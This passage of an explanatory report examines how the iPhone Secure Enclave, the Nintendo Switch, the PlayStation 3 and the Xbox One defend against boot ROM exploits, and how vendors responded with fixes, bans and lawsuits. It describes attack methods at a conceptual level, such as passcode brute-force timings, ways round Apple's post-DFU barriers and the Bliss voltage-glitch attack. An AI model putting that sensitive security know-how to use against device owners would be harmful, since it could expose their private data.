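Nintendo and Sony used updates to defend their own software against console owners. Apple also has to defend an owner's data against whoever is holding the phone. checkm8 and usbliter8 give that person control of the main processor, but most of the data on a modern iPhone stays encrypted. The keys depend on the owner's passcode and a secret inside the Secure Enclave, and the main processor has neither.

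### Two ingredients for each key

According to Apple's platform security guide (2026), the Secure Enclave has its own boot ROM, encryption hardware and protected memory. Every iPhone since the 5s has a Secure Enclave. Its most important secret is the UID, a random number in the chip's fuses that is different for each device. Since the A9, the enclave has generated this number itself during manufacturing, so Apple has no copy. Even the enclave's software can't read the UID and can only have the encryption hardware use it.

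An iPhone encrypts each file with a separate key and encrypts that key with a "class key" shared by all files with the same level of protection. For most personal data, the enclave needs both the UID and the passcode to unlock the class key. The enclave then passes the file's key to encryption hardware that sits between storage and memory. The main processor receives the decrypted file but never the key.

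An attacker who controls the main processor can send the enclave any request they like. But the enclave can't calculate the key without the passcode, which is part of the input. The attacker can't get around this by skipping a check, as they could with signatures. Moving the storage to another phone doesn't help either, because that phone has a different UID.

The Switch's TSEC was much more exposed. Its keys were the same on every early console, whereas someone who extracted an iPhone's UID could attack only that phone. The Secure Enclave also has circuits that stop it if the voltage or clock speed leaves the normal range, which should make attacks like plutooo's harder.

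Not all data gets the same protection. Apple's guide describes several classes, of which three matter most here:

- "Complete Protection" files become unreadable about ten seconds after the phone locks, because the enclave discards the class key.
- "Protected Until First User Authentication" is the default for other companies' apps. The key stays available from the first unlock after a restart until the phone shuts down, even while the screen is locked.
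- "No Protection" files depend only on the UID. The phone can open them without a passcode, and so can an attacker who controls the main processor.

A boot ROM exploit is a poor way to attack a phone that is locked but still running, because the attacker has to restart it to enter DFU mode, and restarting discards the keys that were available after the first unlock.

### How long does a six-digit passcode last?

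A six-digit passcode has only a million possible values, but Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* explains why this is usually enough. Turning a passcode into a key takes about 80 milliseconds, and the calculation has to run on the phone itself because it uses the UID. An attacker can't copy the data and divide the work among many computers.

The enclave also slows guessing by imposing a delay of 1 minute after the fourth wrong guess, then 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 3 hours and, after the ninth, 8 hours. A restart doesn't shorten the delay. After the tenth wrong guess, iOS disables the phone and erases the data if the owner has turned that option on.

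Ten guesses take more than 12 hours and have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit passcode. Without the limit on guessing, an attacker could try all million passcodes in about 22 hours, and would need half that on average.

| Passcode | Possible values | Chance of success in ten guesses | Time to try them all without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 minutes |
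| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 22 hours |
| 8 digits | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 93 days |
| 6 lowercase letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 1 in 218 million | 5.5 years |
| 10 digits | 10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 25 years |

These figures assume a random passcode. Many people choose a birthday or a simple pattern, which an attacker would try first.

The cryptographer Matthew Green published similar times in 2018 for GrayKey, a device that police use to unlock phones. According to AppleInsider's *Researcher estimates GrayKey can unlock 6-digit iPhone passcode in 11 hours*, he assumed that GrayKey could get around the delays.

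Apple has since made the limit harder to remove. Up to the A11, the enclave stored its data in an ordinary memory chip with no security features. The A12 introduced a dedicated secure storage chip, and devices first released in autumn 2020 or later have an improved version that counts the guesses itself. It adds one to the count before checking each guess. Once the count passes the limit, it erases the secret needed to unlock the data, so an attacker who had taken over the enclave should still get only ten guesses. All the iPhones that usbliter8 affects came out too early to have this version, although the eighth-generation iPad, which also has an A12, does.

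### Phones with no enclave

The oldest iPhones that checkm8 affects, the 4S, 5 and 5c, don't have a Secure Enclave, so the main processor enforces the limit on passcode guesses. An attacker who controls that processor can remove the limit. In *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official*, a product announcement from Elcomsoft, Afonin (2022) says the company's software can recover the passcode on these phones and then copy everything. If each guess takes roughly 80 milliseconds, trying every four-digit passcode takes under a quarter of an hour and trying every six-digit one takes less than a day, so only a long passcode still offers much protection.

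### Locking the data after a DFU start

An attacker can sometimes get the passcode without guessing it. Police may persuade or order an owner to reveal it, and a thief may watch someone type it. With the passcode and checkm8, an examiner could at first copy everything on the phone, including data that ordinary backups leave out.

Apple's newer chips and software have a second barrier, which keeps the owner's data locked after a DFU start even if someone enters the correct passcode. This causes the owner little inconvenience, because people usually enter DFU to erase the phone and reinstall its software.

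Apple built the barrier into the A12:

1. Before entering DFU, the boot ROM updates the Boot Progress Register. Apple says that the Secure Enclave uses this register to limit access to user data in different modes.
2. The enclave's own boot ROM then locks a setting called the passcode seed bit, according to Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes*. Nothing can change the bit after that.
3. The bit is one of the inputs when the enclave calculates a key from the UID. Keys that depend on the passcode need it to be set, so the enclave should no longer be able to produce them.

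usbliter8 takes control in DFU, after the boot ROM has updated the register. The barrier should therefore hold, as long as the attacker can't clear the register or get around the lock.

The A12 came out a year before checkm8 became public, so this version wasn't a response to the exploit. The chips that checkm8 affects don't update the register before DFU. On the A10 and A11, iBoot updates it only before the later recovery mode, which checkm8 doesn't need.

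For those two chips, Apple added a software barrier in iOS 14, released in September 2020 with a new version of sepOS, the enclave's own operating system. According to the checkra1n team, the enclave now crashes by design if it receives a request to decrypt user data after the phone has started from DFU. Apple could do this because the enclave's boot ROM checks and starts sepOS separately, and checkm8 gives no control over it. Going back to an older sepOS doesn't easily get around the barrier, because from the A10 onwards the enclave can mix a hash of the running sepOS into its keys. A different version then produces different keys, much as different code did on TSEC.

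Examiners who knew the passcode soon found that they could get around the new barrier on the iPhone 8 and X by removing the passcode before running the exploit. Apple closed this route in iOS 16. Afonin writes that Elcomsoft had its iOS 16 support ready days before the release, when a last-minute change to the enclave "broke checkm8 extraction completely". According to a later Elcomsoft article, the exploit could no longer reach the data if anyone had set a passcode since the last clean restore, even if it had since been removed, but the A9 and older chips never got the barrier.

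Elcomsoft's *Low-Level Extraction for iOS 17 and 18* still reported the same restriction on A11 iPhones. Elcomsoft has no commercial reason to exaggerate Apple's success, so its admission is fairly good evidence that the restriction works on these phones, though other companies may have better methods that they keep secret.

### When the enclave has a flaw too

The iOS 14 barrier did not hold on the A10. In 2020, hackers published blackbird, a flaw in the Secure Enclave's boot ROM on some of Apple's older chips. An update can't remove the flaw, and someone who already controls the main processor can use it to take over the enclave. The checkra1n team announced that it could disable the barrier this way on the A10 and A10X, and Afonin says Elcomsoft also got past it on the iPhone 7.

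Control of the enclave doesn't reveal the passcode or the UID, but it could let an attacker bypass the limit on guesses. The affected chips aren't paired with a secure storage chip that counts guesses independently, so the attacker could probably try every six-digit passcode at full speed within a day.

Apple designed its later chips with this kind of failure in mind. From the A11 onwards, the enclave can detect when someone replaces part of its memory with an older copy, and The iPhone Wiki's *Blackbird Exploit* classifies the A10 attack as one of this type. The A13 also has a Boot Monitor, a separate component that calculates the hash of sepOS. According to Apple's guide, the monitor should keep the keys tied to the genuine software even if the enclave's boot ROM has a vulnerability. The A12 doesn't have one, so the iPhone XR and XS have less protection than the iPhone 11 if someone finds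 another such flaw.

The same two flaws affect the T2, a security chip in later Intel-based Macs. The T2 contains the Mac's Secure Enclave and is the first link in its chain of trust, so an attacker with physical access to the Mac can attack both. According to checkra1n, the barrier Apple introduced with iOS 14 does not cover the T2. If the owner has turned on FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, decrypting the files still requires the login password. The enclave normally allows ten guesses at the login window and at most 30 more through the recovery options, but an attack on the enclave may remove this limit. A long password would still protect the files, for the reasons in the table above.

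### What forensic firms say they can extract

Most of the evidence about extraction comes from companies that sell it. SANS, a security training organisation, independently confirms that tools using checkra1n need the passcode to make a full copy and do not support guessing it.

Without the passcode, examiners can still get the files that the phone needs to open before its first unlock. Afonin lists the call history, account names, unsent message drafts, and some location and app data. AppleInsider reported that Elcomsoft could also extract some email credentials and authentication tokens. These files are a small part of the phone's data, but a call history alone may be enough to identify a journalist's source.

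With the passcode, the companies get much more, including email, location records, system logs and chats from secure messaging apps such as Signal. The table shows what Elcomsoft claims for checkm8.

| Phones | Chip | Full copy with checkm8? |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4S, 5, 5c | A5, A6 | Yes, and the software can recover the passcode |
| iPhone 5s to 6s, first iPhone SE | A7 to A9 | Yes, with the passcode |
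| iPhone 7, 7 Plus | A10 | Yes, with the passcode, after bypassing Apple's barrier |
| iPhone 8, 8 Plus, X | A11 | On iOS 14 and 15, only after removing the passcode; on iOS 16, only if the owner never set one |

Cellebrite, one of the main suppliers to police, has claimed more. 9to5Mac reported that company documents from the time of iOS 15 listed every model from the iPhone 4S to the X as unlockable on any version of iOS. The site attributed this to checkm8 and the flaw in the enclave. But checkra1n, the only public tool that uses the enclave flaw, does so only on the A10 and T2, so Cellebrite either had an unpublished method for the iPhone 8 and X or overstated what it could do.

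According to the same documents, Cellebrite could unlock the iPhone XR, XS and 11 on versions up to iOS 13.7, but needed the passcode on iOS 14 and 15. *Cellebrite Unable to Unlock iPhones on iOS 17.4 or Later, Leak Reveals* (2024) describes later documents, in which Cellebrite had recently added support for the XR and 11 on iOS 17.1 to 17.3.1 and listed the iPhone 12 and newer models on those versions as "Coming soon". The company meanwhile advertised access to nearly all current devices, including those with the latest iOS. The documents don't show which flaws Cellebrite used, but its access to the XR, XS and 11 clearly depended on the iOS version, even though all three have the boot ROM flaw that usbliter8 later exposed.

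usbliter8 itself doesn't directly compromise the enclave, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* notes, although Paradigm Shift warned that control of the boot ROM could open the way to other attacks. Elcomsoft said in July 2026 that it was adding the exploit to its forensic software. Elcomsoft has since announced extraction for the Apple Watch Series 4 and 5 and the second-generation Apple TV 4K, none of which is an iPhone. Apple's barrier may be the reason, or the company may simply have started with easier devices.

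A lawsuit suggests that some companies knew of the flaw before the public did. Magnet Forensics, which makes the police tool GrayKey, sued Paradigm Shift and a former contractor in July 2026. According to iPhoneAddict's *Faille usbliter8 et jailbreak iPhone*, Magnet alleges that usbliter8 came from its own confidential research on the A12 and A13, and that publication made the flaw less valuable to its clients and alerted Apple. A judge ordered the exploit taken offline (Chawake, 2026, *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*). If the allegations are true, Magnet saw commercial value in the flaw despite the enclave, perhaps in combination with other flaws that it hasn't disclosed.

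### Who is at risk?

An ordinary thief gains little from a boot ROM exploit on a phone with a Secure Enclave and a decent passcode, even though the tools are not hard to get. Lilly reports in *Locked iPhones On iOS 13.3 Uncrackable?* that Elcomsoft sold its kit for $1,495, apparently to anyone. The kit could extract some data even from phones that iOS had disabled after ten wrong guesses, but a thief would mostly get what is readable before the first unlock after a restart. A thief can get more from an iPhone 4S, 5 or 5c, or from a phone whose passcode they already know. Erasing an old iPhone before selling it protects the seller's data, because this destroys a key needed to read any of the files.

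The risk is greater for people whose phones the police or a government may seize, such as journalists, activists and suspects. A laboratory can keep a phone for months, so if it can remove the limit on guesses, it has ample time for the 22 hours needed to try every six-digit passcode. On an iPhone 7 or older, a six-digit passcode is poor protection against such a laboratory. On later models, how well the passcode protects the phone depends more on what forensic companies have kept secret.

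Owners of new iPhones are also exposed if the phone is on when someone seizes it. Since 2024, iOS has restarted any iPhone that nobody has unlocked for 72 hours, returning it to the safer state before its first unlock. Tom's Guide's *Your iPhone secretly locks down after 72 hours* reports that Magnet claims it can now preserve the more accessible state after that unlock indefinitely, even if the phone later restarts or loses power. Nobody outside the company seems to know how this works. Owners who expect a search can turn the phone off beforehand, which leaves no such state to preserve.

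Phone owners may still face pressure to reveal the passcode. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border* (2026) describes a US citizen whom border agents stopped at Atlanta airport in January 2025. When they asked for his password, he gave them one that erased the phone, and federal prosecutors are pursuing charges against him for destroying property to prevent its seizure.

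## What can a vendor do beyond the devices already sold?

Nintendo and Sony could not repair the boot ROMs and keys in consoles already sold. They could still fix future consoles, refuse online service to modified consoles, and sue hackers and modchip sellers.

### Correcting new consoles

On 10 July 2018, less than three months after the Switch flaw became public, the hacker SciresM passed on reports of new consoles on which the exploit failed. TechRadar quotes his guess that they had "probably updated ipatches", which are small corrections that only the factory can burn into the chip's fuses.

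Switchbrew's records suggest that Nintendo corrected new consoles in two steps. In the first batch, recovery mode uses a different USB controller inside the chip, which apparently avoids the faulty code. The ipatch that limits the length of a USB request appears only in the second batch, where it replaces an earlier ipatch for that other controller. In 2019, Nintendo built new models around a revised chip.

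The first corrected consoles shipped with old firmware that left them open to another exploit, SciresM's Déjà vu, which attacks the protected part of the main processor. SciresM gave the firmware version as 4.1.0, while HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* gave it as 4.0.1, but both versions were vulnerable. Nintendo had largely closed the hole in firmware 5.0.0, but a buyer could keep it open by never updating. HotHardware advised people who wanted to modify a Switch to buy a used one, or to buy a new one quickly and hope it had the older chip.

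TechRadar wrote that the older consoles, too, could be hacked only if their owners had not updated to firmware 5. This seems to confuse the boot ROM flaw with Déjà vu, since only Déjà vu depends on the firmware.

### What share of consoles is still vulnerable?

TechRadar put the number of exposed consoles at nearly 20 million, close to the total number of Switches sold at the time. GamesBeat's *Nintendo Switch has sold 19.7 million consoles, 87 million games to date* gives that total as 17.79 million at the end of March 2018 and 19.67 million at the end of June. Nintendo had sold 157.20 million by 30 September 2026, according to Gematsu's *Switch 2 worldwide sales top 26.35 million, Switch tops 157.20 million* (2026). Almost every Switch was vulnerable in the spring of 2018, but those consoles now make up about one in eight of all Switches sold.

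Nobody outside Nintendo seems to know when the factories changed over, so the true figure could be somewhat lower or much higher. The new consoles came with old firmware, so Nintendo may have begun correcting them before July, and the end-of-June total would then include some corrected units. But the factories probably kept shipping consoles with the old chip for some time. Nintendo (2019) expected to sell 17.0 million Switches in the year to March 2019, and adding all of them to the earlier total gives a cautious upper limit.

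| Assumption | Vulnerable consoles | Share of 157.20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nintendo corrected every console it sold after March 2018 | 17.79 million | 11% |
| Nintendo corrected every console it sold after June 2018 | 19.67 million | 13% |
| Nintendo corrected none until after March 2019 | 34.79 million | 22% |

These are shares of all consoles sold, not of those still in use. Nintendo World Report notes that the June 2018 figure counts shipments to shops, so some of those consoles had not yet been sold to customers. The oldest units are the most likely to have broken since, although hobbyists have a reason to keep them working.

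The share of vulnerable consoles fell because Nintendo went on to sell about 137 million more consoles, but the correction did not reduce the number of vulnerable ones. Nintendo was still shipping the original Switch in 2026, with 610,000 units between July and September (Theriault, 2026, *Nintendo Reveals Earnings For Second Quarter Of 2026-27 Fiscal Year*). A vendor that learns of such a flaw late in a product's life gains much less from correcting it in new units. The share hardly matters to someone who wants to hack a console, since they need only one old Switch and can buy it second-hand.

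### Modchips for the corrected models

Nintendo's correction fixed a programming error but did not make the chip resistant to fault injection. Team Xecuter, which had planned to sell a product based on the original flaw, later sold modchips that disturb the processor's voltage during startup. These worked on corrected consoles and on models with the revised chip.

Such a modchip requires more money and work than the original exploit, which needs a USB cable and a piece of foil on an early Switch. The owner of a corrected Switch has to buy a modchip for each console, open the case and solder the chip to the circuit board, at the risk of ruining the console. Once installed, the modchip is more convenient, because it stays inside the console and repeats the glitch automatically at every start.

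The factory fix therefore made hacking a new Switch more expensive but not impossible. It probably kept out many casual pirates, though perhaps not those who could pay someone to do the soldering.

### What can a server check when the console may lie?

Nintendo's servers can check whether a console holds data that only Nintendo could have issued. They cannot rely on the console's own report of whether it has been modified, because the owner of a hacked console controls its software and can make it send the same report as an untouched one.

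SciresM described these checks in 2018, and TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is “Unstoppable”* summarises his account. A Switch needs several approvals before it can play a game online:

1. The console identifies itself with a certificate that the factory stored in it and that no other console has. If Nintendo has banned that certificate, the console gets no further.
2. The player signs in with a Nintendo account.
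3. The console asks for permission to use one particular game. For a game on a card, it must send data from a genuine card for that title. For a downloaded game, it must send a "ticket" that contains the console's identity and the account that bought the game.

Nintendo signs a ticket for each digital game it sells. The private key is kept by Nintendo and not stored on the console, so someone who has taken over a console's boot ROM still cannot forge a ticket. A pirate can copy another person's game and its ticket, but the ticket names a different console. SciresM concluded that Nintendo could "perfectly detect" whether someone had bought a digital game.

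A certificate unique to each console lets Nintendo identify the console that made a request, which it could not do on the older 3DS. Nintendo can therefore block one pirate's console permanently, whereas blocking a shared certificate would block every console. An attacker who controls the boot ROM can probably extract the certificate, so Nintendo cannot rely on it to verify that a console is running Nintendo's software.

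These checks detect pirated games better than modified software. An owner who runs Linux and then goes online with games they bought has valid tickets. To detect the modification, Nintendo needs some other sign of tampering, which careful hackers can try to remove.

The checks also have no effect on a console that never goes online. Team Xecuter had advertised its product as "completely future proof", which was roughly true for offline play. TorrentFreak still expected bans to be a "massive deal-breaker" for many people, but it is hard to know how many owners the threat has deterred.

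In February 2011, Sony similarly warned that PlayStation 3 owners who used pirated or unauthorised software would permanently lose access to its online service. Its checks could be evaded too, and a modified firmware that could log in to the PlayStation Network appeared in 2012.

### When a ban hits the wrong person

Game cards are harder to check than downloads because people sell and lend them. Each card has its own certificate. Nintendo can link it to an account when a player claims loyalty points for the game, according to *Nintendo's Method for Detecting Online Switch Piracy*, which quotes SciresM. TorrentFreak also quotes his view that Nintendo should be able to detect people sharing one card's certificate. But a copy carries the same data as the original, so a server cannot determine which is genuine. Nintendo Insider reported in 2018 that Nintendo had begun to ban individual cards'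 certificates.

This problem returned in June 2025 with Nintendo's new console, the Switch 2. The MIG Flash is a cartridge that imitates game cards and loads games from a memory card. That month, its makers released an update that made it work on the Switch 2. Nintendo banned people who used it. According to ITC.ua, users complained that Nintendo banned them even when they had only copied games they owned. A banned console could no longer reach the online store, cloud storage or YouTube.

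People who had never used a MIG Flash could also lose their online access. A seller can copy a card, sell the original and keep playing the copy, which leaves the buyer with a card that looks pirated. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that Nintendo restored service to a buyer who had lost it because of a used game, and that some correspondence and proof of purchase seemed to be enough. It also covered a similar complaint from a popular content creator, but his case was less clear because he had earlier written that he hoped to use his own MIG Flash copies on the console.

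A vendor can make mistakes in deciding whom to ban even if its certificate check is accurate. Early in the Switch's life, homebrew developer Shiny Quagsire found that Nintendo had banned an unhacked console. Digital Trends took this as a sign that Nintendo had banned several consoles linked to the same person.

A larger group of owners complained in September 2026. *Switch 2 Owners Are Getting Banned, and Nintendo Isn’t Saying Why* (Edwards, 2026) describes reports of permanent Switch 2 bans from Asia, Europe and the United States. One owner had bought his console from a well-known Japanese shop two days earlier. At least 150 people posted about the bans on the Chinese app RedNote, though Edwards warns that social media posts are a poor measure of the problem's size. Over the same weekend, several owners found that their consoles worked online again, sometimes after a restart. Some said that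 Nintendo's support staff had blamed a server error, but Nintendo had made no public statement when Edwards wrote. Its support page still called such bans permanent and offered no way to appeal.

A ban can hurt an honest owner more than a pirate. The pirate's games are already on a memory card and keep working offline. Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games* reports that the owner of a banned console can't redownload their purchases or install games from Game-Key Cards, which are sold in shops but require a download. Signing in with another account doesn't help, because the ban applies to the console.

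The bans described here only cut consoles off from online services. Nintendo's 2025 user agreement also allows it to make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part", according to Fortune (2025).

### Sony's case against George Hotz

Sony sued George Hotz and several other hackers in January 2011, soon after he published the PlayStation 3 root key. According to JOLT Digest's *Sony Computer Entm't Am. v. Hotz*, Sony accused him of trespass and of breaking his contract with Sony, two computer crime laws, and a US copyright law against bypassing technical protections. Sony also subpoenaed the internet addresses of visitors to his website to show how popular it was, which drew criticism.

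Sony and Hotz agreed on 31 March to settle, and the court entered a final judgment on 11 April. Hotz accepted a permanent injunction against breaking into Sony products, getting around their security, or publishing information that would help others do so. Bendel (2011), in *George Hotz Settles, Consents To Permanent Injunction*, notes that the injunction covers any "Sony product", not just the PlayStation 3. Technologizer's *Sony and George Hotz Settle PS3 Hacking Lawsuit* (2011) reported that neither side disclosed the full terms, and JOLT Digest mentions no payment.

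Because Hotz settled, the court never decided whether publishing the key was illegal. It had not yet ruled on his objection that a California court had no authority over him.

In Sony's joint statement with Geohot on the PlayStation Blog, Sony's general counsel said that the company had sued to protect its intellectual property and its customers, and that the injunction achieved this. The injunction stopped one capable hacker from working on Sony's products, but it could not make the key secret again. The Next Web's *Sony Settles Case with PS3 Hacker Geohot* (2011) reported that many people considered it futile to remove his files because the methods had already spread online.

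The lawsuit also made Sony unpopular. The hacker collective Anonymous attacked its servers in response and called for a boycott of its shops. JOLT Digest suggests that settling may have been Sony's best way to limit the damage to its image.

### The prosecution of Team Xecuter

US prosecutors had a stronger case against Team Xecuter than Sony had against Hotz, because the group made money from piracy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced* describes an enterprise with more than a dozen members, including developers, website designers, manufacturers and resellers. The group sold devices for hacking the Switch, the 3DS and other consoles, and some of the devices came preloaded with pirated games.

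Gary Bowser, a Canadian who ran the group's websites, was arrested abroad in September 2020 and pleaded guilty to two federal crimes in October 2021. Prosecutors asked for five years in prison, partly to deter others. According to TorrentFreak (2022), his lawyers asked for 19 months, arguing that he was not the mastermind and that the people who earned the most had used him. In February 2022, the judge sentenced him to 40 months.

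Bowser also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution. Engadget's *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence for video game crimes* reports a further $10 million to settle Nintendo's civil lawsuit, bringing the total to $14.5 million. The indictment also names Max Louarn, a French citizen, and Yuanning Chen, a Chinese citizen. Neither was in US custody when the judge sentenced Bowser.

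A company that sells hardware needs a website, a factory and a way to take payments, all of which investigators can trace. The law is much less useful against a published exploit that anyone can copy for free. Convicting Bowser did not make the Switch's chip any harder to glitch, so other modchip makers could continue after Team Xecuter stopped.

Nintendo can sometimes keep software out of a store without a trial. In 2023, the developers of Dolphin, a program that plays GameCube and Wii games on a computer, planned to release it on Steam, an online games store. Fortune reports that Nintendo sent a legal demand to Valve, the store's owner. Valve removed the listing, and Dolphin's developers postponed the release indefinitely.

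### The case for letting owners in

Homebrew developers argue that people should be able to run their own software on hardware they have bought. The PlayStation 3 is their best example, because Sony advertised the ability to install Linux and later removed it. Technologizer notes that Hotz's hack let owners restore that feature but also let them run pirated games and cheats.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, was also concerned about research. According to JOLT Digest, the EFF argued that the settlement restricted "lawful communication and investigation" by stopping Hotz from sharing even information he had obtained legally. It also thought Sony's term "circumvention devices" was broad enough to cover his original research.

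The argument for repair is strongest when the vendor no longer wants to help. Lu, for example, needed a boot ROM exploit to revive his NVIDIA media box. The argument for preservation is similar, because games that depend on a download will become hard to install once the vendor closes its servers. Owners of banned consoles already have this problem. Emulators such as Dolphin can keep old games playable after the original consoles wear out.

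Nintendo's *Circumvention Devices* states that using such devices to play unauthorised copies is unlawful, and that many courts around the world have ruled against the devices. Nintendo also has a practical point, because the same exploit that starts Linux can start a pirated game, and a MIG Flash works the same way whether its owner bought the games or downloaded them. But that doesn't justify a permanent ban for someone who copied only their own cards. Vendors could meet some of the demand by offering a supported way to run other software, as Sony did until 2010, and by letting people keep playing the games they own after the servers close.

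### How much did piracy cost?

The Justice Department says that Team Xecuter caused video game companies an estimated loss of more than $65 million, but it doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Such an estimate depends heavily on how many of the people who pirated a game would otherwise have bought it.

Even if the $65 million figure is right, it is modest compared with the size of the business. At $60 a game, it equals the price of about 1.1 million copies, spread over several consoles and companies. Nintendo had sold 86.9 million Switch games by June 2018.

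Sales of Switch games show no obvious collapse after the flaw became public. At the end of June 2018, Nintendo had sold about 4.4 games for each console. By September 2026, with 1.59 billion games sold, that had risen to about 10.1. A permanent flaw in roughly the first 20 million consoles did not stop the Switch from becoming one of the best-selling consoles ever made, but these figures don't prove that piracy was harmless. Owners buy more games the longer they have a console, most of the later consoles did not have the flaw, and sales might have been higher without piracy.

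## Can a better design prevent or delay the break?

The original Xbox One is a good test because Microsoft designed it to withstand the attacks that had defeated earlier consoles. It went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. That is a very long time for a console to go without a public break, though good design was probably not the only reason.

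### Trusting only one chip

Tony Chen worked on protecting the Xbox against cheating and piracy from 2011, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), Chen claimed that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had lasted almost six years without this happening. He overstated the PlayStation 4's record, since hackers could already run copied games on units with old firmware.

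3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's account of another of Chen's talks, explains the design aims. Console makers sell the hardware below cost and earn their money from games, so they must treat the owner as the attacker. Chen's team assumed that an owner could tap every pin of the main chip and replace any other part with something that imitates it. But the features inside the chip are so small (28 nanometres) that altering them would cost too much, so the designers trusted only the main chip. They assumed that an attacker could have changed anything the chip read from flash storage, the hard drive or even working memory.

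Microsoft aimed to make modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to stop every possible attack. According to 3mdeb, Chen described a group that bought several consoles, scraped away the layers of the chip, and worked out where to drill to disable its protections. Such an attack needs laboratory equipment worth far more than $600, so it doesn't count as a failure by Microsoft's standard.

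Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) give some indirect support for this approach in *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards. They complain that researchers often cite modchips as a reason to develop ways of detecting tampered boards, but rarely discuss the security architecture. If the main chip doesn't trust the board, detecting changes to the board matters much less.

### The one part Microsoft couldn't replace

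Microsoft could update almost everything else. According to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), which reproduces the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, each layer of software had its own protection, and the keys changed between versions, so breaking one version did not automatically let someone decrypt or run the next. Each key was available only at the boot stage that needed it. A small security processor inside the main chip also used fuses to reject old versions, which TSEC on the Switch could not do.

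Before Bliss, another exploit, Collateral Damage, let hackers copy games from the console, but it attacked system software that Microsoft could update.

The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a detailed account of Gaasedelen's talk, quotes Chen's view that a bug in the security processor's boot ROM would be the only software mistake Microsoft could not recover from. The team kept the boot ROM's code to about 19 kilobytes. mike_hearn, who summarised the talk on Hacker News, writes that Microsoft wrote it from scratch instead of using a supplier's code. It does little more than turn on some memory, set up memory protection and read the next boot stage from storage. Someone eventually recovered the code by photographing the chip with an electron microscope, but this hardly helped attackers because nobody found a bug in it.

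Hackers had broken the previous console, the Xbox 360, with fault injection, so Microsoft also built in several defences against it:

- The boot ROM pauses 37 times for random periods, which makes it hard to time a fault. These pauses account for about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions it runs.
- Fuses turn off the status signals that would otherwise reveal which step the processor has reached.
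- The code passes 13 checkpoints and keeps a running hash of its progress, so it can detect a skipped step and restart.
- Memory protection divides the memory into 12 regions and confines each part of the boot code to the regions it needs.

### Two faults in one start

Bliss gets around these defences with two brief voltage drops during a single start. The first interrupts the code that sets up memory protection, so the protection never turns on. The second disturbs the routine that copies the beginning of the next boot stage from storage. The attacker can write to that storage, so the routine is copying the attacker's data when it fails. The processor then takes its next address from that data and jumps to the attacker's code.

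Each fault would have been much less useful without the other. According to The CyberSec Guru, Gaasedelen first managed to redirect the processor with one fault, but memory protection confined his code to a small part of the boot ROM's work. Once he could stop that protection from starting, he gained full control of the security processor before it had checked any signatures or revoked any old software. He could then use its encryption hardware to decrypt the later boot stages. The "private keys" that TechSpot says the attack can reveal shouldn't be taken to mean Microsoft's signing keys, which the console doesn't need to contain.

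Reports differ on how often Bliss succeeds. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, which reproduces Gaasedelen's slides, gives a success rate of about 1% for each fault, or about 1 in 10,000 for both together. The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026) gives odds of one in a million. The 1 in 10,000 figure fits better with The CyberSec Guru's report that the attack takes between one and 30 minutes to succeed. An average of 30 minutes would require about six attempts a second at 1 in 10,000, but more than 500 a second at one in a million, which is hard to believe when the chip has to restart each time.

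Without the memory protection, one fault with a 1% chance of success would have been enough, and the attack would have taken less than 20 seconds on average at the same speed, instead of 30 minutes. A third obstacle of the same kind would have raised the average to about two days. That is a long time to wait for a console to start, but an attacker who only wants to decrypt its firmware needs to succeed just once.

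Pure Xbox reports that Gaasedelen calls the result a "hardware hack that cannot be patched". It works only on the 2013 model, not the later Xbox One S or X. The CyberSec Guru says Microsoft turned on detectors for sudden voltage drops by the end of 2014, so some units of the 2013 model may be safe too. In *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of Microsoft slides, Weston (2018) lists glitch protection as a feature of the Xbox One X. Gaasedelen suspects that someone could use another fault to disable the detectors, but he hasn't shown this.

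The attack is also not yet easy to copy. *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, by Torus, describes an outsider's attempt to reproduce it, which began when the recording of the talk came out in March. By May, the outsider had reproduced the first of the three faults Gaasedelen presented, a preparatory one that turns the status signals back on.

### Did Microsoft meet its $600 target?

A better design held off the break for more than 12 years, but it probably no longer does. If an attack costs D to develop once and c in parts and labour for each console, and N people use it, the average cost per console is D/N + c. D can be enormous, but once the attack is public and many people use it, D/N becomes very small and the average cost is close to c.

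Gaasedelen spent about two years on Bliss, using special measuring equipment and millions of automatic restarts, and wore out several storage chips. Someone who copies the finished attack needs only a cheap microcontroller, a few other parts and three or four soldered wires, with the parts costing far less than $600. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* notes that somebody could now build a modchip to automate the faults.

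The Xbox One break came too late to matter much to Microsoft, which needed the protection to last through the years when the console made most of its money, and it lasted that long. TechSpot expects the practical threat to be limited because newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One.

### Comparing the five cases

The table shows the time from a device's launch to the first public break of its boot ROM or signing keys. The last two columns describe an attacker using a finished exploit.

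| Device | Launch | Public break | Years | Equipment and work per device | Did a later revision close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | 4.1 | Software only, on a console with old enough firmware | Yes, later models had new fixed loaders |
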